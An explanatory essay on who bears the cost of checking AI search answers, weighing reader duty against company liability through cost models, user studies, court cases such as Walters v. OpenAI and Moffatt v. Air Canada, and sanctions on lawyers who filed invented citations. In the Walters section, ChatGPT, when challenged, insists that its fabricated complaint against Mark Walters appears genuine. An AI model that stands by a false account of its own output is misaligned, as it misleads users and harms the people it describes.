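# Who bears the cost of verification when AI answers replace source lists

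## How answer engines changed the work of checking

For most of the web's history, a search engine replied to a query with a source list, a ranked set of links to web pages with a short extract from each. The reader opened a page and took the answer from it. An answer engine replies with text written by an AI model, usually with links to web pages attached. The one most people encounter is Google's AI Overviews, which appears above the source list on the results page. Google counted more than 2.5 billion monthly users for it in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. Google also runs AI Mode, which replaces the list with a conversation. AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026, according to data from the web traffic firm Similarweb that Goodwin (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*.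 OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity also offer answer engines.

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes the change as a move from navigation, where people choose among sources, to synthesis, where they read a single answer. This change leaves open who checks the answer. Checking, or verification, means finding out whether a statement's source supports it and whether it is true, which takes time, attention and sometimes money. One view leaves this cost with readers. A second puts it on the companies behind the answers, and a third, milder view makes those companies responsible only after someone complains. A fourth would pay publishers and fact-checkers from a common fund.

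### One question, asked twice

Suppose someone looks up what year Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out and gets a list of about ten links. The extract from The Hollywood Reporter has 2023 and the one from Netflix has 2024. Because both extracts are on her screen, she notices the disagreement and opens a page or two. Perhaps she works out that a film can open in cinemas one year and on a streaming service the next. This takes about a minute and doesn't feel to her like checking, but while looking for the answer she has chosen a source, read it and formed some view of whether to believe it.

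Now she puts the same question to an answer engine. Besides searching for her words, the model writes several related queries and runs them at the same time, a technique that Google, in its guide for website owners, calls query fan-out. (In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to extra queries about herbicides or ways to remove weeds without chemicals.) Google's ordinary ranking systems find pages for these queries, and the system picks out the relevant passages. A version of Gemini, Google's AI model, customised for Search then writes a text from those passages, and the system attaches links to pages that support the text. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the models go on looking for supporting pages while they write. A link may therefore lead to a page that the system found to support a sentence, rather than the page the sentence came from.

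An AI answer can hide disagreement between its sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes an overview that gave 2024 as the year of Levy's film, although the pages it cited gave two different years. A source list would have shown the reader both. She can still open the sources and read them, since the median overview in the paper's sample had eight links. But reading sources used to be how she found the answer, and now that she already has one, it is an extra task she can skip.

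Not everyone read carefully when search engines returned only a list of sources. In the Pew Research Center panel data behind *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked a search result on only 15% of their visits to pages without an overview. Many people evidently took what they needed from the extracts, or gave up. But each extract comes from an actual page and appears with the site's name, and the next extract may contradict it, so even readers who didn't click got some checking without any extra effort.

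### How often an answer appears

Estimates of how often Google showed AI Overviews in 2026 range from about 14% to 42% of searches. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries from Google's public Trends pages through a fresh browser in Virginia between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and an overview appeared for 13.7% of them. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded the searches of 1,065 US users in January and February, as part of an experiment on clicking, and found overviews on about 42%.

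Much of the gap probably comes from the mix of queries. About half of the trending queries concerned sports, where the rate was 9.8%. Phrasing mattered even more: an overview appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and for 9.5% of the rest. Only about 8% of the trending queries were questions. If half had been, the same two rates would have produced an overall figure of about 37%. People at their own computers don't type what is trending, so the panel is the better guide to what an ordinary user sees, at least in Chrome on a desktop computer, the only setting Agarwal and Sen's extension could record.

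The date of measurement matters too. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, so any increase had to come from Google and not its users. The US rate rose from 42% to 67%. These rates are higher than most because the queries came from collections of real searches that include many questions, but the increase is clear enough. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites Similarweb's figure of 43% of US searches in July 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports about 48% for the same time, from the marketing firm Semrush. The rate can also jump suddenly. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026), which draws on daily tracking of search results, reports a rate near 27% for brand names through most of that month and 90.5% on 27 September.

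The kind of query matters more to the work of checking than how often overviews appear overall. In the trending sample, overviews appeared for 84.3% of queries that began with "how" and 73.4% of those that began with "why", against 47.9% for "who". Readers are most likely to get a written answer when they want an explanation, which takes longer to check than a name.

### What a check consists of

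To check an answer fully, a reader finds the source, reads it, compares it with the answer, and judges whether the source is reliable. Links make the source easy to find, but if a paragraph has eight of them, she still has to work out which one goes with which sentence. The comparison can be harder than it looks. In the sample of Xu and colleagues, one overview described NASA's Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while the cited pages described a loop around the Moon that never enters lunar orbit. A reader who takes "around" and "orbit" to mean the same thing could read the right sentence and still miss the error.

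The first three steps establish support, meaning that the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it, but not whether the claim is true. Another overview listed tickets for the Coachella festival as on sale through the ticket seller AXS. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, but the claim may well have been true. A false claim that the cited page does support is more dangerous. Aral and colleagues recall that Google's engine once advised people to eat rocks for nutrients. The advice came from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, so a reader who checked the source would have found it there. Only the fourth step, judging the source, catches this kind of error.

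Aral and colleagues describe an answer in which Google's engine attributed higher rates of infection and haemorrhage to women who had had an abortion. The study it referred to had found those higher rates in women who had decided against one. Researchers at the University of Washington noticed the error.

Google wrote in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that it designed overviews to show only information that high-quality web results support, and that they therefore generally do not "hallucinate" (make things up) as other AI systems might. Even if the system works as designed, an overview's accuracy still depends on whether those web pages are right.

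*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes an imbalance in scientific publishing that also applies to answer engines. An author puts an argument together once, but everyone who wants to verify it has to do the checking again. When writing took more effort, that effort kept out some of the poor work. AI has greatly reduced the effort of producing plausible text, but has not reduced the effort of checking it to the same degree. The imbalance is greater with an answer engine than with a journal, since the engine may write a new text for every query, and no earlier reader will have checked that exact text.

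### Four parties and four costs

The reader is one of four parties with a stake in AI answers. The model developer trains the model, and the deploying platform puts it in front of users. Google is both. A search service that licenses another company's model is only the platform, and it can withhold a doubtful answer but usually cannot retrain the model. Everyone else affected is a third party, such as the publisher whose page supplied the facts, the fact-checker handling a false story, or the person the answer describes.

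These parties divide four kinds of cost among them, and a wrong drug dose shows the difference.

| Cost | What it covers | With a wrong drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keeping a false answer from appearing | The company improves retrieval, or shows no overview for questions about doses |
| Checking | Examining an answer that has appeared | The reader compares it with the leaflet in the package |
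| Error | The harm when nobody catches it | Somebody takes too much |
| Repair | Putting things right afterwards | A user reports the mistake and the company corrects the answer |

Spending more on one kind of cost can reduce another, and the combination with the lowest total cost seldom has the fewest errors. Google could prevent every false AI overview by showing none, but users would also lose the correct ones. In practice it withholds some. Google wrote in 2025 that it tries to keep overviews off highly sensitive or dangerous topics, that they may not appear for breaking news, and that it holds sources to a higher standard on subjects such as health and money.

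Website owners already do part of the checking. Google asks them to look for factual errors on their own pages and keep those pages up to date, so that its AI features represent them accurately. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, reported in November on a new Google page, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which includes instructions for owners whose content Google has misattributed. Publishers who follow these instructions take on the work of correcting answers that Google's system wrote.

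### When a reader has reason to check

Whether a particular reader should bother comes down to a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find the error if there is one, *L* the reader's own loss from relying on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in ten is wrong, a check finds four errors in five, and a reader values her time at 30 cents a minute. If a wrong film date would lose her a quiz point she values at $1, a check is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $1, or 8 cents. A one-minute check takes 30 cents of her time, so she should accept the answer unchecked. If a wrong drug dose would mean a $5,000 loss, a check is worth $400 and takes five minutes, or $1.50 of her time. Even if only one such answer in a thousand were wrong, the check would be worth $4,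 and she should still make it. She could reasonably skip it only if the chance of error were below about one in 2,700.

So the reader who doesn't check the film date is making no mistake. With a source list, she had to spend that minute to get any answer at all. The answer engine saves her that time, which is a real benefit over many small questions. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* contains much the same rule. Google says overviews can "take the work out of searching", warns that they "can and will make mistakes", and advises people to check important information in more than one place.

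She cannot easily know *p* or *d*. She cannot observe *p* directly, and a fluent paragraph looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Published audits are of limited help. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of the claims in their overviews lacked support in the cited pages, but an unsupported claim can be true and a supported one can be false. The value of *d* depends on how she checks. Suppose that six errors in ten are departures from the cited page and the other four are mistakes already in it. Opening that page can then reveal at most the six, however carefully she reads. To catch the rest she needs a second, independent source, which raises *c*.

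The more serious gap is that *L* covers only the user's own loss. Suppose a landlord looks up an applicant and reads, falsely, that he has a fraud conviction. If the landlord turns him away, the landlord loses perhaps $50 worth of time finding another tenant, while the applicant loses a home, which we can value at $5,000. Suppose also that one such answer in fifty is wrong, and that a check has the same four-in-five chance of finding the error. A five-minute check costs the landlord $1.50 but is worth only 80 cents to him, so he doesn't make it. Counting the applicant's loss as well, the check is worth about $81. Even a careful, well-informed landlord can make this choice, because a correct calculation of his own losses leaves out the applicant's.

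A reader who checks an AI answer and finds an error protects herself, but the next person to ask may get the same false answer unless she reports it. Reporting it through the feedback button that Google provides under each overview takes her another minute, and almost all the benefit goes to other people.

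## The case that readers should check

Google prints a warning at the bottom of its AI Overviews. The philosopher Kenneth Boyd quoted it in July as "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses" in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (2026). In November 2025, Google tested a much larger box with the added advice that it's a good idea to check in multiple places, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025). In June 2026, after a Munich court held Google liable for false statements in an overview, the company said in its public reply that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

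There is a serious argument for this position, though it also suits Google, which loses nothing when readers spend time checking. Suppose two people ask when the last train to Brighton leaves. One is writing a short story and the other has to catch the train. They type the same words, so the company can't tell which of them will be stranded if the answer is wrong. The reader knows, so she can check when it matters and not bother when it doesn't. In terms of the earlier rule, the company may have the better idea of *p*, the chance of an error, but only she knows *L*, how much an error would harm her.

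OpenAI's 2023 terms of use asked users to evaluate the accuracy of an answer "as appropriate for your use case". The clause appears in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), a brief from a lawsuit over a false ChatGPT answer. OpenAI's expert witness, Jules White, argued there that a developer can't monitor the accuracy of each text as the model writes it, or tell whether the text matches what the user wanted. He thought that holding answers back for review would destroy the main benefit, which is getting new text within seconds. Companies can guess at the stakes from the subject, as Google does with health and money, but only crudely, because someone looking up a drug dose may need it for a crossword rather than for treatment.

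Checking everything would also take a lot of time. If each of the 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews spent one minute checking one answer that made no difference to them, they would spend about 42 million hours in total.

Readers also have the means to check. They can open the links, and Google suggests on its help page that they try the ordinary results and ask the question in several versions. They can't switch overviews off, but after any search, those who would rather choose and judge their own sources can click a "Web" filter that shows only text links.

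### What an unchecked answer saves

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft timed 90 people as they made five decisions. Each decision was a choice between two SUVs for a delivery business, based on which had more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants used a conventional search engine that returned links, and the others used a tool that returned text written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. People with the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per decision on average, against 3.4 minutes for people with links, and they liked the experience much better. On the first four decisions the two groups were about equally accurate, at 95% and 92%.

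The researchers had picked the fifth pair because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. It often gave the cargo space of a 2020 Toyota 4Runner with the seats up, when the task called for the seats down. For that pair, 47% of the people with the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with links.

These figures give a rough idea of when the faster method is also the better one. Relying on the AI answer saves 1.8 minutes, worth 54 cents at the earlier rate of 30 cents a minute, but it makes a bad choice 46 percentage points more likely on a question the model tends to get wrong. If one question in ten is of that kind, relying on the answer is worthwhile as long as a bad choice would cost the reader less than about $12, and the limit rises to about $117 if it's one in a hundred. For most searches, a bad choice would probably cost less than either amount, but for the purchase of a delivery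 vehicle it would cost more. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and better models make such questions rarer, which raises the limit without removing it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The lawsuit behind OpenAI's brief is the best-known case in which a court has considered how a reader should interpret a false AI answer. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun-rights website AmmoLand, wanted a summary of a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl sat on the board of the foundation, an advocacy group. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation and entered only the complaint's web address.

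The version Riehl was using had no internet access, as its first reply stated. He entered the address again and got a summary of an embezzlement case against an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. On his third attempt, the summary named the defendant as Mark Walters, a nationally known radio host and a friend of his. Walters had never been the treasurer, and the real complaint had nothing to do with him.

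Riehl was well placed to check. He had the actual complaint, had seen a press release about it, and knew that Walters played no part in the foundation's finances. He looked online for the accusation and found nothing, then looked up the case number ChatGPT's summary gave and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. Finally, he phoned the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up. The whole process took about ninety minutes, according to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and Riehl never published the accusation.

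OpenAI argued that the error was obvious from the start. But according to a footnote in its own brief, Riehl testified that for a while he suspected the text might describe another lawsuit against Walters that ChatGPT had found in files closed to the public. He had known Walters for more than ten years and had seen ChatGPT invent things before, yet he still had to look it up. When he challenged the summary, ChatGPT replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters.

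Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled against him on three grounds, each sufficient by itself. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have read the text as stating "actual facts". Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it had the higher degree of fault that US law requires when the plaintiff is a public figure. He had also conceded that he suffered no actual damages. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a system known to make things up. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes Cason's reply that this "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", because OpenAI would be liable however much care it took.

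Cason gave the disclaimers considerable weight but considered them together with facts particular to Riehl. A line directly below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and the terms of use had a similar clause. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it couldn't open the link, the lawsuit was newer than anything in the model's training data, and he knew from experience that its answers could be fictional. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a warning would be enough without those other signs. If it would, Goldman observes, lawsuits of this kind have no future. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts can continue to give disclaimers this much weight as people come to trust AI and use it in their work.

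Someone reading an AI Overview, which draws on current web pages and usually links to them, sees few of the signs that Riehl saw.

*Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the ruling for the incentives it creates. Companies have a reason to warn users and reduce errors, because both helped OpenAI win. Journalists have a reason to check with better sources, because a newspaper that printed the accusation would be easier to sue than OpenAI. By then OpenAI had made its terms blunter, telling users that they "must evaluate Output for accuracy".

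### Lawyers who didn't check

Courts already hold lawyers who use AI fully responsible for checking its answers. Language models sometimes cite cases that don't exist, and lawyers have put these citations into court filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court dealt with such material. It had 712 entries in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, as the legal data company Vaquill (2026) reports. Of these, 1,492 came from the United States, and 587 of the American entries involved lawyers. The database includes warnings as well as sanctions.

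The penalties can be serious. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided on 3 June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the filing. A New York federal judge ordered another lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The order made him pay for checking that he had skipped and they had done.

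Using a better tool doesn't remove the reader's duty to check. Legal research products that search real case databases gave false information in 17% to 33% of tests, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used one of these products, and the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

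The duty fits lawyers because they sign the filing and are paid to prepare it. Checking whether a cited case exists takes a few minutes with a legal database, and the result is nearly certain, so *c* is low and *d* is close to one. (Checking whether the case supports the argument takes longer.) The other side and the judge will probably look the case up too, so a lawyer who skips the check runs a real risk of being caught. The sanction then adds to the lawyer's own *L* some of the loss that would otherwise fall on the client, the opponent and the court. Even for lawyers, the amount of checking required varies with the AI tool and what it was used for, according to Vaquill's report of the American Bar Association's guidance.

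It is hard to tell how well the sanctions work. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October. Lawyers' use of AI has also grown, and nobody knows how many filings with AI-written passages were accurate, so the rise doesn't show that sanctions fail. But after three years of well-publicised penalties, some lawyers still don't look up every case they cite.

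People representing themselves are the largest group in the American entries, with 885. Most have no legal training, and many can't afford a lawyer. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who analysed the database, called it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed" by these tools, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. Judges tend to go easier on self-represented people than on lawyers. Of the 50 newest decisions in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, at the end of May 2026, 30 concerned self-represented people. Fourteen of those people got a warning or an admonishment, and three had to pay money, at most $1,000. Of the 20 decisions that involved lawyers, four led to a referral to a professional regulator.

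So even in court, people have less of a duty to check when a judge can fairly expect less of them. The duty fits an ordinary reader at home even less well, because she signs nothing, no opponent goes through her sources, and her question is seldom as easy to settle as whether a case exists. The professional duty carries over best to people such as journalists and doctors, who pass answers on to others who rely on them, and poorly to someone who is only trying to find something out.

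### Knowing which answer to doubt

Matching effort to stakes works only if readers can tell roughly which answers are doubtful, and a wrong answer usually looks like a right one. On the fifth decision in the SUV experiment, 30 people with the AI tool asked only one question. Twenty-three received the wrong answer, and all 23 made the wrong choice. The figure for the 4Runner was oddly small for a large car, but nobody who saw it asked again. Afterwards, people with the AI tool rated its results as reliable as people with links rated theirs.

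A defender of the view could reasonably reply that the participants got a flat $4 with no bonus for correct choices. They had nothing to lose from an error, so by the earlier rule they were right not to check, and people spending their own money might behave differently. But the group with links worked for the same flat fee, and 93% of them got the fifth decision right. They had to open pages to get any answer, and the pages had the right number.

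Google's warning does little to help readers decide which answers to check, because it appears whether the answer is good or bad. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong. A reader who takes the warning seriously will give every answer a 10% chance of being wrong, which doesn't help her pick out the one that is. Boyd compares the company to a friend who gives confident directions to a restaurant, adds that he is only human, and disclaims all responsibility when you get lost. It's true that he is only human, but that gives you no reason to doubt any particular turn. If he had told you he wasn't sure about the last left turn, you would have known to check it, and it would be fair to blame you if you didn't.

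Spatharioti and colleagues tested something close to this in a second experiment with 120 people. Some participants saw numbers highlighted in red when the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less. On the decision the model tended to get wrong, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% or 58% of people with it, depending on whether confident numbers were also highlighted in green. The groups with highlighting did better mostly because they asked a second question.

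This is probably the best evidence for leaving the checking to readers, since it shows that people will check when they know where to look. But the researchers designed the difficult decision so that the model had low confidence in its mistakes. A confident error would have appeared without a red mark, or even in green. The company also has to produce the signal, so it still bears some of the cost. Links are not a substitute for the signal, since Aral and colleagues cite a large experiment in which adding references raised people's trust in AI search results even when the references were wrong.

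### When the harm falls on someone else

When an AI answer is about somebody other than the reader, that person depends on the reader's knowledge and good will. In the Munich case, Google's overviews had falsely tied two publishers to scams, and Google's defence that users know not to trust AI blindly was little comfort to them. Riehl, who read the false answer about Walters, happened to be his friend and to have the real complaint. But the landlord in the earlier example knows nothing about the applicant except what he reads in the answer.

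The best reply is that the law can hold readers liable for harm to others, as it does with lawyers. A newspaper that prints a false accusation from a chatbot can face a libel suit, so its editor has a reason to check beyond curiosity. Liability works when the reader uses the answer publicly, but it works badly when he acts on it in private. The rejected applicant never learns why the landlord turned him down, so he can't sue anyone or correct the false statement. He may not even be able to find the statement. When Riehl and Walters typed in the same words the day after the original conversation, ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation.

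A broad reading of the Walters ruling would make this worse. Under that reading, a reader who doubts the answer hasn't been misled, and one who believes it without checking isn't reasonable, so the person described has no claim against the company in either case. But Cason limited her ruling to a reader in Riehl's position, and Tedone expects the real test to come from cases where someone relied on the answer or spread it and the damage was serious. A defender of the reader's duty could accept an exception for such cases and keep most of the position, because most searches aren't about a named person or company, and in those searches a mistake usually harms the reader.

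## The case that the companies behind the answer should check

Even when a mistake harms only the reader, she may not be the best person to look for it. If the company checks an answer before showing it, one check benefits everyone who asks the question. Law and economics has a standard version of this argument. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider".

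Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that Calabresi wanted to minimise the total cost of accidents. He counted the harm itself, what people spend on avoiding it, the hardship when one person bears a loss alone, and the expense of running the courts. Under his test, a judge decides which side was better placed to weigh the risk against the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. That side pays however careful it was, so the judge doesn't have to work out how much care would have been enough.

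Pardolesi and Tassone describe a Venice case from 2003 in which a girl fell against a glass wall during a gym class and was badly hurt. The school could have fitted unbreakable glass, while the girl could have avoided the accident only by staying out of the class. The court held the education ministry liable, partly because the school was in the best position to control the risk.

Unlike the girl, the reader of an AI answer can open the links and check for herself. So the case for making the company check has to show that it can do so with less effort than she can, and give some reason to think it won't check enough unless errors cost it money.

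### One check for many readers

Suppose 100,000 people see the same false statement and each spends two minutes finding out that it's false. That takes 3,333 hours in total, worth $60,000 at the earlier rate of 30 cents a minute. If an employee earning $60 an hour had spent half an hour checking the statement before anyone saw it, the check would have cost $30. The employee would also have to check true statements, because nobody knows in advance which ones are false, but so would the readers.

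This comparison is unfair to the view that readers should check, because on that view only those with enough at stake would do so. If that is one reader in a hundred, their 1,000 checks still cost $600, 20 times the company's $30, and the other 99,000 readers go on believing something false.

The company also does not need to know which readers have to catch the last train to Brighton, because it decides once for everybody and can work from the average. If 100,000 people ask and a wrong time would leave one in a hundred needing a $60 taxi, the error would cost them $60,000 in total. With a one-in-ten chance of error, the expected loss is $6,000, far more than the $30 it costs to check.

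The advantage shrinks as fewer people see the same statement.

| Readers who see the statement | Cost if all of them check | Cost if one in 100 checks | Cost of one company check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $60,000 | $600 | $30 |
| 5,000 | $3,000 | $30 | $30 |
| 50 | $30 | 30 cents | $30 |
| 1 | 60 cents | less than 1 cent | $30 |

When an answer appears only once, as ChatGPT's accusation against Mark Walters apparently did, the company gains no economy of scale by checking it. This may be common, because answer engines can write a new answer for every query.

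A newly written answer can still repeat an old mistake, though. GPT-3.5 repeatedly gave the wrong cargo space for the Toyota 4Runner, and correcting that figure would have helped everyone who asked, however the answer was worded. A company that stops its system from treating satirical sites as sources prevents a whole class of errors, including ones that only one person would have seen. Checking by machine should also cost far less than $30, which could lower the break-even point to a handful of readers or even one.

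### Whether companies would check anyway

Bhardwaj argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that without company liability, readers bear the entire burden of telling true from false. That goes too far, because Google withholds AI overviews on some sensitive subjects without a court ordering it to. Companies also have a commercial reason to be accurate, since people may stop using an answer engine that misleads them.

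But people leave only if they notice that an answer is wrong. Someone given the wrong train time finds out at the station, but someone who reads a false statement about infection rates after an abortion may never find out. Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge, even afterwards, whether they got what they needed. The idea comes from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) stress that the same seller diagnoses the problem and supplies the remedy, as when a mechanic tells you which part has failed and then sells you a new one. Darby and Karni argued that competition wouldn't stop sellers from recommending unnecessary work.

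An answer engine also does two jobs, finding pages and selecting which to rely on. Unlike a dishonest mechanic, who knows what the car needs, the company behind the engine usually doesn't know which of its answers are false. It gains nothing from the false answers themselves, but it saves money by not checking, and its users can't see whether it has checked.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, created markets of this kind in a laboratory with 936 participants. Each buyer needed either a cheap product or an expensive one but didn't know which. The seller knew, and chose what to supply and what to charge. In some markets, the seller had to supply something that met the buyer's need, a rule the researchers called liability. In others, buyers could see which product they had received, recognise sellers from earlier rounds, or choose among several sellers.

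Liability had a crucial effect on how well the market worked. Letting buyers see which product they had received made at best a minor difference, as did letting them recognise sellers. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability, sellers still frequently supplied products that didn't meet buyers' needs.

The experiment is evidence against relying on competition alone, but weaker evidence for lawsuits, because its rules made it impossible for a liable seller to supply too little. A court can only make a company pay after the harm is done, and only if someone notices it and sues.

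### Standing by the answer

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, published in The Guardian after the Munich ruling, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that a company is responsible for summaries written by people it hires, so it should be equally responsible for those written by an AI model. Otherwise the law would reward companies for replacing writers, lawyers and doctors with machines that are cheaper and also free them from liability. This argument doesn't depend on what checking costs anyone. It applies as much to an answer that one person sees as to one that 100,000 people see, so it covers the cases where the cost argument is weakest.

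However, treating AI like a human writer may help readers less than it seems to. A newspaper that misprints a train time doesn't usually have to compensate a reader who misses the train, but it may owe damages to someone it falsely accuses of a crime. Equal treatment would therefore do more for Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler whom a Google overview falsely described as a sex offender, than for the traveller to Brighton. MacIsaac has sued Google in Ontario.

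Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google shows 16,000 mistaken AI overviews a second. They base this on more than five trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10%, but they count every search as if it had an overview. Measurements in early 2026 found overviews on 14% to 42% of searches, which would reduce the estimate to roughly 2,200 to 6,700 a second. That is still a lot, although they accept that most of the errors are harmless.

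A Canadian small-claims case shows what standing by an AI answer can mean. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow the reduction after the trip. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the 90 days, and got no refund.

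In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and that it had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on the site, but Rivers said it hadn't explained why customers should double-check one part of its website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

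The link under the false answer therefore didn't protect Air Canada from liability, which matters for answer engines that rely on links. But the decision has limited value as precedent. The law professor Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, in a mailing-list post headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024). Rivers based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, and Moffatt was asking about the airline's own fares, so Air Canada could check any answer against its own rules. The airline claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the case doesn't show whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

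It also took Moffatt fifteen months to recover about $650. If a hundred customers had lost that much and only five had claimed, the airline would have paid $3,250 and the other 95 would have lost a total of $61,750. A company that expects few claims has much less reason to check its answers than it would if it had to pay for all the harm.

### Developer and platform

Two companies may be behind an answer. Suppose a travel site licenses another firm's model, and the model's answer includes a made-up visa rule. The developer could have trained the model to respond "I don't know". The site could have given the model the government's page on visas, or shown no answers to visa questions. Neither company could easily have taken the other's precautions.

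Platforms can greatly affect how reliable AI answers are. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a study of legal work in which o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time, improved the analysis but invented more citations than a tool that retrieved documents before answering, which substantially reduced such inventions. But platforms can't solve the problem just by spending more. In the economic model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), a firm picks a base model and then pays to make it more reliable. Each further cut in errors costs more, and errors never reach zero. At some point, the next dollar would probably do more good if the developer spent it.

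Some measures require both the developer and the platform to act. The red highlighting that helped people in the SUV experiment used probabilities from inside the model, which a platform can show only if the developer makes them available.

This complicates Calabresi's idea, because there may be no single cheapest cost avoider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the usual conclusion from the economics of accidents, that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that isn't liable will invest too little in reducing it.

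### Contracts and insurance

Developers and platforms can move the cost between themselves by contract. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that any contract between them can affect which one bears the risk of liability. They usually do this with an indemnity, a promise to cover another company's losses. If a traveller wins $10,000 from the travel site over the invented visa rule and the developer has indemnified the site, the developer ends up paying. If the site has indemnified the developer, the site pays even when the traveller sues the developer.

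A licence can also leave the platform with nearly all the responsibility. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) contains a version of Apache, a common open-source licence, adapted to models whose files anyone can download. Its terms make users "solely responsible" for deciding whether to use the model and its outputs, and require them to accept that the model may produce false statements. A company that passes the model on may sell a warranty or an indemnity, but only at its own risk. These terms are more reasonable for a downloadable model than for one a platform can only rent, because a company that has the files can retrain the model itself.

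If the two companies can bargain freely, it may matter little which one the law makes liable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses one case in which making the developer liable for accidents changes neither anyone's profits nor how much they invest in safety, because the developer charges the companies that use its model higher fees. But the traveller isn't a party to that bargain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that contracts divide liability between the companies without allocating any of it to the person harmed.

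Insurance is the other way to move the cost, but in the United States it has become harder to use. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by outsiders. One clause, *Exclusion* (Insurance Services Office, 2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI, a category that normally includes libel. A broader clause also excludes bodily injury and property damage, according to the law firm Fenwick. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most businesses hadn't checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

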